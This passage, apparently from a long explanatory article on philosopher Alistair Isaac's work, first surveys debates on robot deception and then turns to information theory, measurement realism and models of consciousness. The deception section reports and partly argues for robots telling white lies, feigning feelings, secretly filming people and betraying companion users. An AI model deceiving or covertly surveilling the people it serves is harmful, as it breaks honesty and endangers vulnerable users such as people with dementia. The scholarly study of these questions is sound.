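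The second example reverses the first. Some American athletes knelt during the national anthem to protest racial imbalance in police use of force. Their protest raised factual questions about how often police use force against minorities and whether the pattern shows bias, but much of the public response was about patriotism and respect for the flag. Bridewell and Isaac see a trap here for groups with little influence. Breaking a norm may be their only way to get attention, but it lets opponents defend the norm and ignore the facts behind the protest. A patriot might also kneel if he ranks individual liberty above patriotism in that setting.

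They recommend a method from negotiation, in which the parties ask whether they want to share values at all, then identify how their preferences differ and where the conflict comes from. This seems sensible, and would probably be more helpful at Andre's table than another statistic.

It is less clear that Andre is being rational. Bridewell and Isaac suggest that he may be following, among other norms, "Preserve entrenched beliefs", and anyone who ranks that norm high enough can justify ignoring almost any evidence. His group loyalty could also be an ulterior motive, in which case he might be bullshitting or pandering. The theory helps Iman ask what is driving Andre, but she cannot use it to decide whether he is arguing in good faith until she knows which of his goals count as norms.

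### Deception about the robot itself

Danaher's main complaint is that Isaac and Bridewell consider only what a robot says. A robot can also mislead through its looks and movements, and Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception by what they are about:

- External state deception concerns the outside world. A medical robot might mislead a patient about their health in order to sell unnecessary treatment.
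- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has an ability or feeling that it lacks, for example by crying.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability that the robot does have. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Isaac and Bridewell could accept most of this. Averted eyes create an expectation of privacy, much as a statement creates an expectation of truth. Danaher suggests that their theory might extend to such signals, and his definition of robotic deception keeps their central idea that the signal serves an ulterior end.

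He then asks whose end the deception serves. In Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote, and a robot's friendly remarks may likewise serve its manufacturer. Isaac and Bridewell's nested models can accommodate this, since a user could represent the manufacturer as another agent with its own goals. But the question complicates the case of HAL, because a HAL that lied skilfully would have spared the crew's lives while deceiving them on behalf of the people who planned the mission.

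Danaher applies what he takes to be Isaac and Bridewell's rule, that deception is acceptable when it serves a greater good, to most hidden state deception. He makes an exception for robots that act as friends, companions or carers. Following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, he calls these relationships "thick" because they are held together by a shared history and carry duties of loyalty. A companion robot that secretly works against its user's interests betrays that user, and the greater good does not easily excuse betrayal. This exception restricts the 2017 argument because the robots that Isaac and Bridewell most want to integrate are the ones most likely to form thick relationships.

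Danaher is more permissive about superficial states than Bridewell, who told Gizmodo that any robot able to signal human-like emotions would be deceptive. Danaher replies to critics of such robots that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings, so if a robot consistently acts like a friend, its user is entitled to treat the friendship as genuine. Another philosopher of robotics, Sætra, doubts that superficial and hidden states can be separated so neatly. According to Esposito and colleagues, he objects that people infer hidden states from surface cues, so a robot that seems affectionate also affects what people believe about its hidden states.

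### Deception that nobody intends

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, consider deception from the point of view of the person deceived. They do not cite Isaac and Bridewell, but their argument bears on the claim that robots should join in human deceit. They hold that a robot deceives people if it leads them to think that it cares about them or understands them, whatever its makers intended. For example, some people with dementia come to believe that a toy doll is a real baby, and will even give up their bed for it, although the toymaker never meant to fool them.

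Isaac and Bridewell themselves stopped requiring an intent to deceive in 2014, but their theory still requires a motive of some kind, and the doll has none. The theory can therefore help a listener reason about a devious speaker, but it is of little use to someone whom a machine misleads by accident.

The two pairs also disagree about whether integration is good. Isaac told Gizmodo that people will come to see robots as more like themselves if the robots can lie in socially positive ways, and he welcomed this because it would help people and robots work together. Sharkey and Sharkey think the same perception is harmful. Children might prefer an agreeable robot to other children, who expect some give and take. Relatives might visit an old person less often because the robot seems to be company enough. A school short of teachers might put a robot in charge of a class that the robot does not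 understand.

Bridewell's point that listeners can always weigh what they hear is a fair answer for a healthy adult buying a car, but a poor one for a toddler or someone with advanced dementia. Companies design companion robots for both groups. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) therefore looks at how people with dementia experience a robot as evidence of whether it is deceiving them.

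Sharkey and Sharkey would allow some illusions. They accept that robot pets can comfort people, and judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society. For sensitive uses, such as caring for children or frail old people, they would prohibit a robot until its manufacturer had shown that it was beneficial, much as drug companies have to test a medicine. Isaac and Bridewell judge a deception by its goal, which is easier for a robot to represent than the deception's effects over several years. But a deception with a kind goal can have bad effects, and a robot that checked only its own motives would not detect them.

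### What people approve of

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested Danaher's three categories on 498 people recruited online. Each person read one of three short stories. In the first, a care robot tells Maria, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years earlier. In the second, a robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot in a home goods shop helps a colleague carry a couch and says it will be sore the next day, although it cannot feel anything.

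| Story | Kind of deception | Mean approval (−100 to 100) | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secret filming | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Feigned soreness | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned soreness, but on average they approved of the first and disapproved of the second. This supports Isaac and Bridewell's claim that an act can be deceptive without being wrong. When asked to justify the robot's behaviour, 58% of those who read about Maria gave one of the common reasons, such as sparing her feelings or preventing harm. Only 24% of those who read about the filming and 27% of those who read about the soreness did so.

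The answers also suggest that Danaher was right to ask whose goals a robot serves. About 80% of those who read about the filming said someone besides the robot was being deceptive, and most of them named the owner or manager of the house. For the other two stories, roughly three-quarters or more of readers blamed only the robot.

Rosero and colleagues used only one story for each type of deception, so their survey cannot show whether the type or the goal matters more. The lie to Maria is external and meant kindly. Danaher's medical robot, which lies to sell treatment, also deceives externally, but people would presumably have strongly disapproved of it.

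The third story comes closest to the small talk Isaac recommends, since the robot complains about its work to bond with its colleagues. Most readers disliked this, which counts against the idea that such talk will help robots fit in. But they may have objected to the outcome rather than the small talk, because the colleague, worried about the robot, asks another worker to carry the couch instead. A robot that feigned interest in a colleague's sports team would be a fairer test.

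More recent work has not settled the matter. Esposito and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot's deceptive movements made games more entertaining, but people also adapted to the tricks or grew more suspicious. They propose robots that reveal their lies through seemingly involuntary signs, which would make the deception both more human and more transparent, and suggest testing this with students in a problem-solving game. The approach might suit a game better than a compliment, since praise for a haircut may not make a colleague feel better if they can see that the robot is lying.

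Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Are social robots inherently deceptive?*, adapted a standard psychological test to see whether people attribute mental states to a social robot. They provisionally found that people readily do so, even attributing false beliefs to it, without a deceptive story or complicated interaction. If this holds up, a robot may give people a mistaken idea of its mind before it says anything, and teaching it when to tell a white lie will not correct that.

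## Research on information, measurement and consciousness, 2013–2026

At Edinburgh, Isaac developed his thesis's comparison of perception to thermometers into a general view of knowledge. On his University of Edinburgh profile, he treats measurement as the model case of both representation and learning about the world. He holds that a successful representation is homomorphic to its target, so what people learn from it is the target's structure. Isaac applies this view to the senses and physics, where he studies how scientists measure fundamental constants such as the charge of the electron. He also returned to the thesis's account of natural information.

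### Meaning in Shannon's theory of information

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication deals with how much redundancy a channel needs if the receiver is to be sure enough of the message. Shannon measured the information in an event *e* by how improbable it is:

I(*e*) = −log P(*e*)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin that lands heads provides one bit, and a fair die that lands on two provides about 2.6 bits. The entropy of a source is the average information provided by all its possible events, weighted by their probabilities. Shannon called meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem, and philosophers usually conclude that his theory covers the quantity of information but not its content.

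Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, disagrees. Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park had developed much the same mathematics independently in order to break the Enigma code. They needed to know what a string of symbols revealed about the settings of the machine, so they measured how far one event changes the probability of another:

I(*e*₁ : *e*₂) = log [P(*e*₂ | *e*₁) / P(*e*₂)]

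If someone rolls a die out of sight and reports a two, the probability that the number is even doubles from 1/2 to 1. Since log₂ 2 = 1, the report carries one bit in favour of "even". If the report is "not a two", five faces remain and two of them are even, so the probability falls to 2/5, which is 0.8 times its earlier value. Log₂ 0.8 is about −0.32, which is weak evidence against "even". The value is zero when the report leaves the probability unchanged.

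Isaac lists these values for every possible event in what he calls an s-vector, which he identifies with the meaning of the sign. The s-vector of "two" contains +1 for "even", +1.58 for "less than three" and minus infinity for "odd". In the thesis, each entry recorded how probable a state is once the sign has occurred, but now it records how much the sign changes that probability. The experience of vermilion in the earlier example would have entries of +2 for cinnabar, +0.32 for the tomato and −1.81 for the white cloth.

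The formula gives the same number in both directions, so smoke is exactly as informative about fire as fire is about smoke. This is a difficulty because the word "dog" refers to dogs, but dogs don't refer to the word. Isaac replies that smoke means a set of changes in probability, and that this set doesn't itself mean anything. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why people call smoke a sign of fire and not the reverse. Isaac explains that by appealing to the creatures that use the signs. Smoke is easy to notice and fire is important, so people usually infer fire from smoke. Someone who sees flames through the window in a door infers smoke from fire, and covers their face before opening it.

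Isaac also cites experiments by Bullinaria and Levy, who tried to extract word meanings from counts of which words occur near each other. They compared many kinds of vector on tasks such as synonym questions from an English test for foreign students. The s-vector with every negative entry replaced by zero did best, and the unmodified s-vector did worst. Isaac attributes this to a shortage of text, since two words may fail to appear together by chance and so produce a large negative entry. This is plausible, because the modified vector's lead grew when Bullinaria and Levy used less text. But the experiments support only the positive half of Isaac's theory, which also treats negative entries as part of the meaning. For example, smoke is evidence against a thunderstorm as well as for a fire.

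The s-vector also changes the problem of error. Damp, smouldering grass can give off smoke without fire. Isaac says that this smoke is not in error, because it means only that fire has become more probable, which is true. The white cloth example in the thesis raised the same worry that signs of this kind can never be wrong. Isaac tentatively suggests that a sign may misrepresent the world if the probabilities themselves change. Shannon's theory assumes that they are stable and that long-run frequencies reflect them, a condition called ergodicity. If a new disease began to turn leaves red in June, red leaves would be weaker evidence of autumn than their old s-vector implies. Isaac leaves the details to future research. Even if those details can be worked out, mistaking a tomato for cinnabar while the probabilities remained stable would still not count as an error.

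### What the senses can reveal

In *Realism without tears I*, Isaac (2019) traces structural realism about perception to the German physiologist Johannes Müller, who argued in the 1830s that people directly perceive the states of their own sensory nerves. An electric current produces a flash in the eye but a taste on the tongue, and light or pressure can also make someone see a flash. The quality of a sensation therefore can't simply be a copy of a quality in its cause.

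Müller compared the senses to physics, where Newton had found the law of gravity without knowing what gravity is, and he did not conclude that the outside world is unknowable. Isaac classes Müller's view as structural realism because it limits knowledge to relations.

In 1912, J. W. Bridges objected that Müller should not have grouped the taste of a battery with the taste of food, because the two are nothing alike. Isaac answers that both stimuli excite the same nerves, and that people describe ordinary and unusual sensations in the same terms, as when someone presses on an eyeball and reports seeing purple.

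The second part, *Realism without tears II* (Isaac 2019), compares two theories of perception that psychologists usually treat as opposites. Müller's student Hermann von Helmholtz held that the mind infers the world from sensations that are only signs of it. The American psychologist J. J. Gibson held that people pick up facts about their surroundings directly. Both gave movement a central role. A square image in the eye could come from many differently shaped and tilted surfaces, but a viewer can tell which one it is by moving their head. Isaac argues that Helmholtz and Gibson disagree about how people gain this knowledge but agree that it is knowledge of shapes, positions, changes and other relations.

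Colour gives Isaac another reason to prefer relations. The exact shades of a red pen and a yellow pen vary with the light, but one stays redder than the other. Philosophers who say that experience reveals exact colours must accept that it is nearly always wrong, and those who say that it reveals only rough colours must explain why people experience such fine shades. Isaac admits that relations can also mislead, as when a small nearby object looks like a large distant one in a forest on a moonless night, but he claims that they do so less often.

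Isaac asked a similar question about hearing in "Prospects for timbre physicalism" (2018). Timbre distinguishes a violin from a flute playing at the same pitch and loudness, and philosophers disagree about whether such qualities belong to sound waves, events or objects. In Isaac's example, a thud from the next room carries information about both the thing that fell and the wall in between.

### Fixed points in physics

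The comparison with instruments supports realism about perception only if instruments reveal facts about the world, and several philosophers of measurement doubt that they do. Hasok Chang and Bas van Fraassen point out that the first people to put numbers on a thermometer had to assume that the fluid rises evenly with temperature, because they would have needed another thermometer to check. Eran Tal makes a related point about the world's official time, which is a weighted average of many atomic clocks. The clocks that agreed best with earlier averages get the most weight. Such cases lead many philosophers to coherentism, the view that a measurement succeeds by fitting in with theory and with other measurements.

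In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019), Isaac accepts these histories but argues that two features of good measurement depend partly on what the world is like. One is convergence, when methods that rest on different assumptions give the same result. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, from the random jiggling of grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the electric charge on drops of oil, and treated the jiggling as a nuisance. Both assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement is not independent evidence for that, but neither assumed a value for the constant.

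The other feature is precision, the degree to which repeated measurements agree. Astronomers can change whether Pluto is a planet by redrawing the category, but nobody can bring readings of 99° and 101° closer together by redrawing categories, because the distances between numbers do not depend on anyone's theory of heat. Repeated readings can agree closely only if something in the world is stable. In the late nineteenth century, physicists typically measured Avogadro's constant and the charge of the electron to two or three significant figures. Millikan reached four in 1911, and by 2014 physicists had at least nine for Avogadro's constant and eleven for the charge of the electron.

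Isaac calls his conclusion fixed point realism, the view that successful measurements truly represent stable points in the world and that the pattern of distances between these points describes them completely. The boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen, for example, would keep their relative positions even if physicists replaced their theory of heat. Other structural realists usually rely on equations that survive a change of theory, such as Newton's laws, which remain as a limiting case of relativity. Isaac's position would hold even if the old equations did not survive.

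Theory is harder to remove than this suggests. Without the assumption that matter consists of particles, Perrin's and Millikan's results would not be values of the same quantity, and there would be no agreement to explain. Isaac could reply that any later theory would still have to explain why two such different procedures give the same number. That seems right, but the fixed point is then a constraint on future theories, and scientists still need a theory to describe it.

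The 2019 paper on physics is also in some tension with his work on perception. In that paper, a procedure counts as measurement only if it uses distances, not just order. Colour experience may pass this test, since the colour solid has distances. But according to *Realism without tears II*, perception is most reliable for comparisons such as "redder than", while judgements of size and distance often go wrong. These comparisons, the most reliable part of perception, are therefore the least like measurement in the strict sense.

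Isaac has also examined realism about mechanisms, the organised systems of parts that biologists use to explain how a body or brain works. In a co-written 2021 paper listed on PhilPeople, he identifies a tension in the idea that mechanisms form objective hierarchies. Scientists pick out parts by their role in a particular system, but also want the same parts to fit into a single nested order.

### Escaping from Zanzibar

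Measurements can also agree for bad reasons. In an old story among measurement scientists, a retired captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day at noon, setting his watch by the clock in a watchmaker's window, while the watchmaker sets the clock by the gun. In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac (2022) uses the name "Zanzibar" for any group of measurements that agree with one another but no longer correspond to reality. He argues that precision helps scientists escape from this kind of false agreement.

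His main example is the speed of light, which physicists measured about 17 km/s too low for several years:

| Year | Source of the value | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson, rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson, light split along two paths | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel, similar method | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson, refined | 299,776 ± 14 |
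| 1942 | Birge, recommended value | 299,776 ± 4 |
| 1947 | Essen, waves in a metal cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Aslakson, radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand, light over several kilometres | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |
| 1957 | Official value | 299,792.5 ± 0.4 |

The later values lie about four standard deviations from Raymond Birge's recommendation. In 1957, Birge noted that eight of the early results, from four different methods, had agreed twice as well as their stated errors predicted. He suspected that each investigator kept looking for mistakes until the answer came close to the accepted one, and then stopped.

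Radar broke the pattern during the Second World War, when British engineers guiding bombers found that their distance measurements were more accurate if they used a higher speed of light. Carl Aslakson, working on an American system, then found that radar distances disagreed with ground surveys. After checking the equipment and calculations, he used the surveyed distances to calculate a new value for the speed of light. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same discrepancy, and her correction implied almost the same speed, 299,792.3 km/s.

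This history also provides the strongest objection to Isaac's argument. The 1935 measurement started the bandwagon because it seemed so precise, and the error came to light because radar results did not cohere with the ground surveys. Isaac acknowledges both points. He replies that the surveys tied the search to real distances, which mattered for guiding aircraft, and not just to other pieces of theory. But a ground survey is itself a measurement, with its own instruments and corrections. Precision had a more limited role, because it can reveal that two results disagree but not which one to believe. Birge's value would put a radar distance of 100 kilometres out by five or six metres, a difference too small for a cruder radar to detect.

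The 1935 result was also less precise than it appeared. Birge obtained the ±6 by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. The full set gives ±13.3, which puts today's value only about 1.3 standard deviations away. This supports Isaac, because the discrepancy then came from overstated precision. But Birge had to judge which observations to trust, which counts against Isaac's claim that scientists can assess precision by statistics alone.

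Isaac's other remedy is to hide the answer from the people who analyse the data. At Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, physicists measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider secretly altered the rate of the experiment's clock, and each of the six analysis groups had a further hidden shift in its data. The groups could not stop when they reached the expected answer, because they could not recognise it. This deals directly with the habit Birge described, though it would not reveal a fault in the apparatus that affected all six groups.

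### Models of what consciousness is not

Consciousness is harder to measure, because researchers can't compare an instrument's reading with someone else's experience. They can record brain activity, behaviour and what people say, but these are at best signs of the experience. In *Apophatic science*, Bridewell and Isaac (2021) propose a way for computer models to help. Their earlier models of deception represented beliefs and goals, and they now wanted to build human-like agents that also reproduce the division between conscious and unconscious processes.

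Bridewell and Isaac named their method after apophatic theology, which describes God by saying what God is not. A modeller starts with a theory of consciousness, builds it into a program or robot, and checks how many of the phenomena that scientists associate with consciousness the model reproduces. The modeller assumes that the model is not conscious and concludes that the theory left something out, so the next model has to reproduce more. They call this "refutation by implementation".

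One well-known theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Supporters of the theory would call a robot that worked this way conscious, but many of their opponents would not. Bridewell and Isaac take neither side. They treat "not conscious" as a working rule to help research progress, and do not claim that machines can never be conscious.

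However, the rule weakens the word "refutation", because supporters of the broadcast theory have no reason to give it up over a verdict that the modeller assumed in advance. The useful evidence is how much each model reproduces, and researchers could compare models on that basis without the rule. The rule's main benefit is that it stops them from declaring success too early.

The Brains blog published three commentaries on the method in October 2023, and Bridewell and Isaac (2023) responded in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5*. Michel (2023), in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness*, agrees that the method could save theorists from having to call very simple programs conscious. But he defends functionalism, the view that consciousness is nothing more than the right kind of processing. Bridewell and Isaac had objected that functionalists replace experience with something easier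 to measure. Michel replies that people can have two concepts of one thing without realising it, and that experiments may show that a certain brain process and a certain experience are the same.

Michel's more practical objection is that modellers can't decide what to include without a theory. For example, people who concentrate on one task often fail to notice something in plain view. Supporters of the broadcast theory think this reveals something about consciousness, but some of their rivals disagree, so it is unclear whether reproducing it in a model is progress. Bridewell and Isaac's 2021 paper leaves the choice of phenomena to the sciences of the mind, which is little help when those sciences disagree.

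Another commentary, *Computational Modeling and Consciousness* (2023), warns that researchers who begin agnostic about the nature of consciousness will end agnostic too, and that this creates ethical problems. This is a serious concern for anyone who builds human-like agents, because a modeller who reports "not conscious" as a rule can't use that report to decide whether a machine might suffer.

### Measuring experience

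The newest of Isaac's papers on PhilPeople are from 2025. In "Phenomenal structure: What is it and what is it for?", he sets out a research programme for studying experience through its structure, and distinguishes three kinds:

- Geometric structure is the arrangement of qualities by similarity, as in the colour solid.
- Group-theoretic structure corresponds to perceptual constancies. In mathematics, a group is a set of changes that can be combined and undone, such as rotations. A cup seems to keep its shape as someone turns it round and back.
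- Dynamic structure corresponds to how good or bad possible actions seem. A hot pan, for instance, feels like something to let go of.

The first kind continues the thesis, while the other two add how experience stays stable and how it prompts people to act. Constancies may be hard to describe with exact mathematics because, as Isaac stressed in 2019, colours do not stay strictly constant when the light changes. If so, a mathematical group would describe an ideal that colour experience only approximates.

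Isaac's other paper of 2025, "Metrological legitimacy and the human sciences", continues his long-running inquiry into whether psychologists measure the attributes they put numbers on. The standards he set out for physics in 2019 show why this question is difficult. A patient who rates a pain at 8 and later at 4 has put the two pains in order, but nothing guarantees that the first was twice as bad, or that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 7 to 8. Vision scientists have done better. They have estimated how strongly the eye's receptors respond to each wavelength both by asking people to match colours and by recording from the retinas of animals such as cows, and the results agree closely. This is the kind of convergence Isaac looks for in physics, but it establishes only the sensitivity of cells in the eye. Researchers have no second method of measuring the experience of colour itself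 that bypasses people's own judgements.
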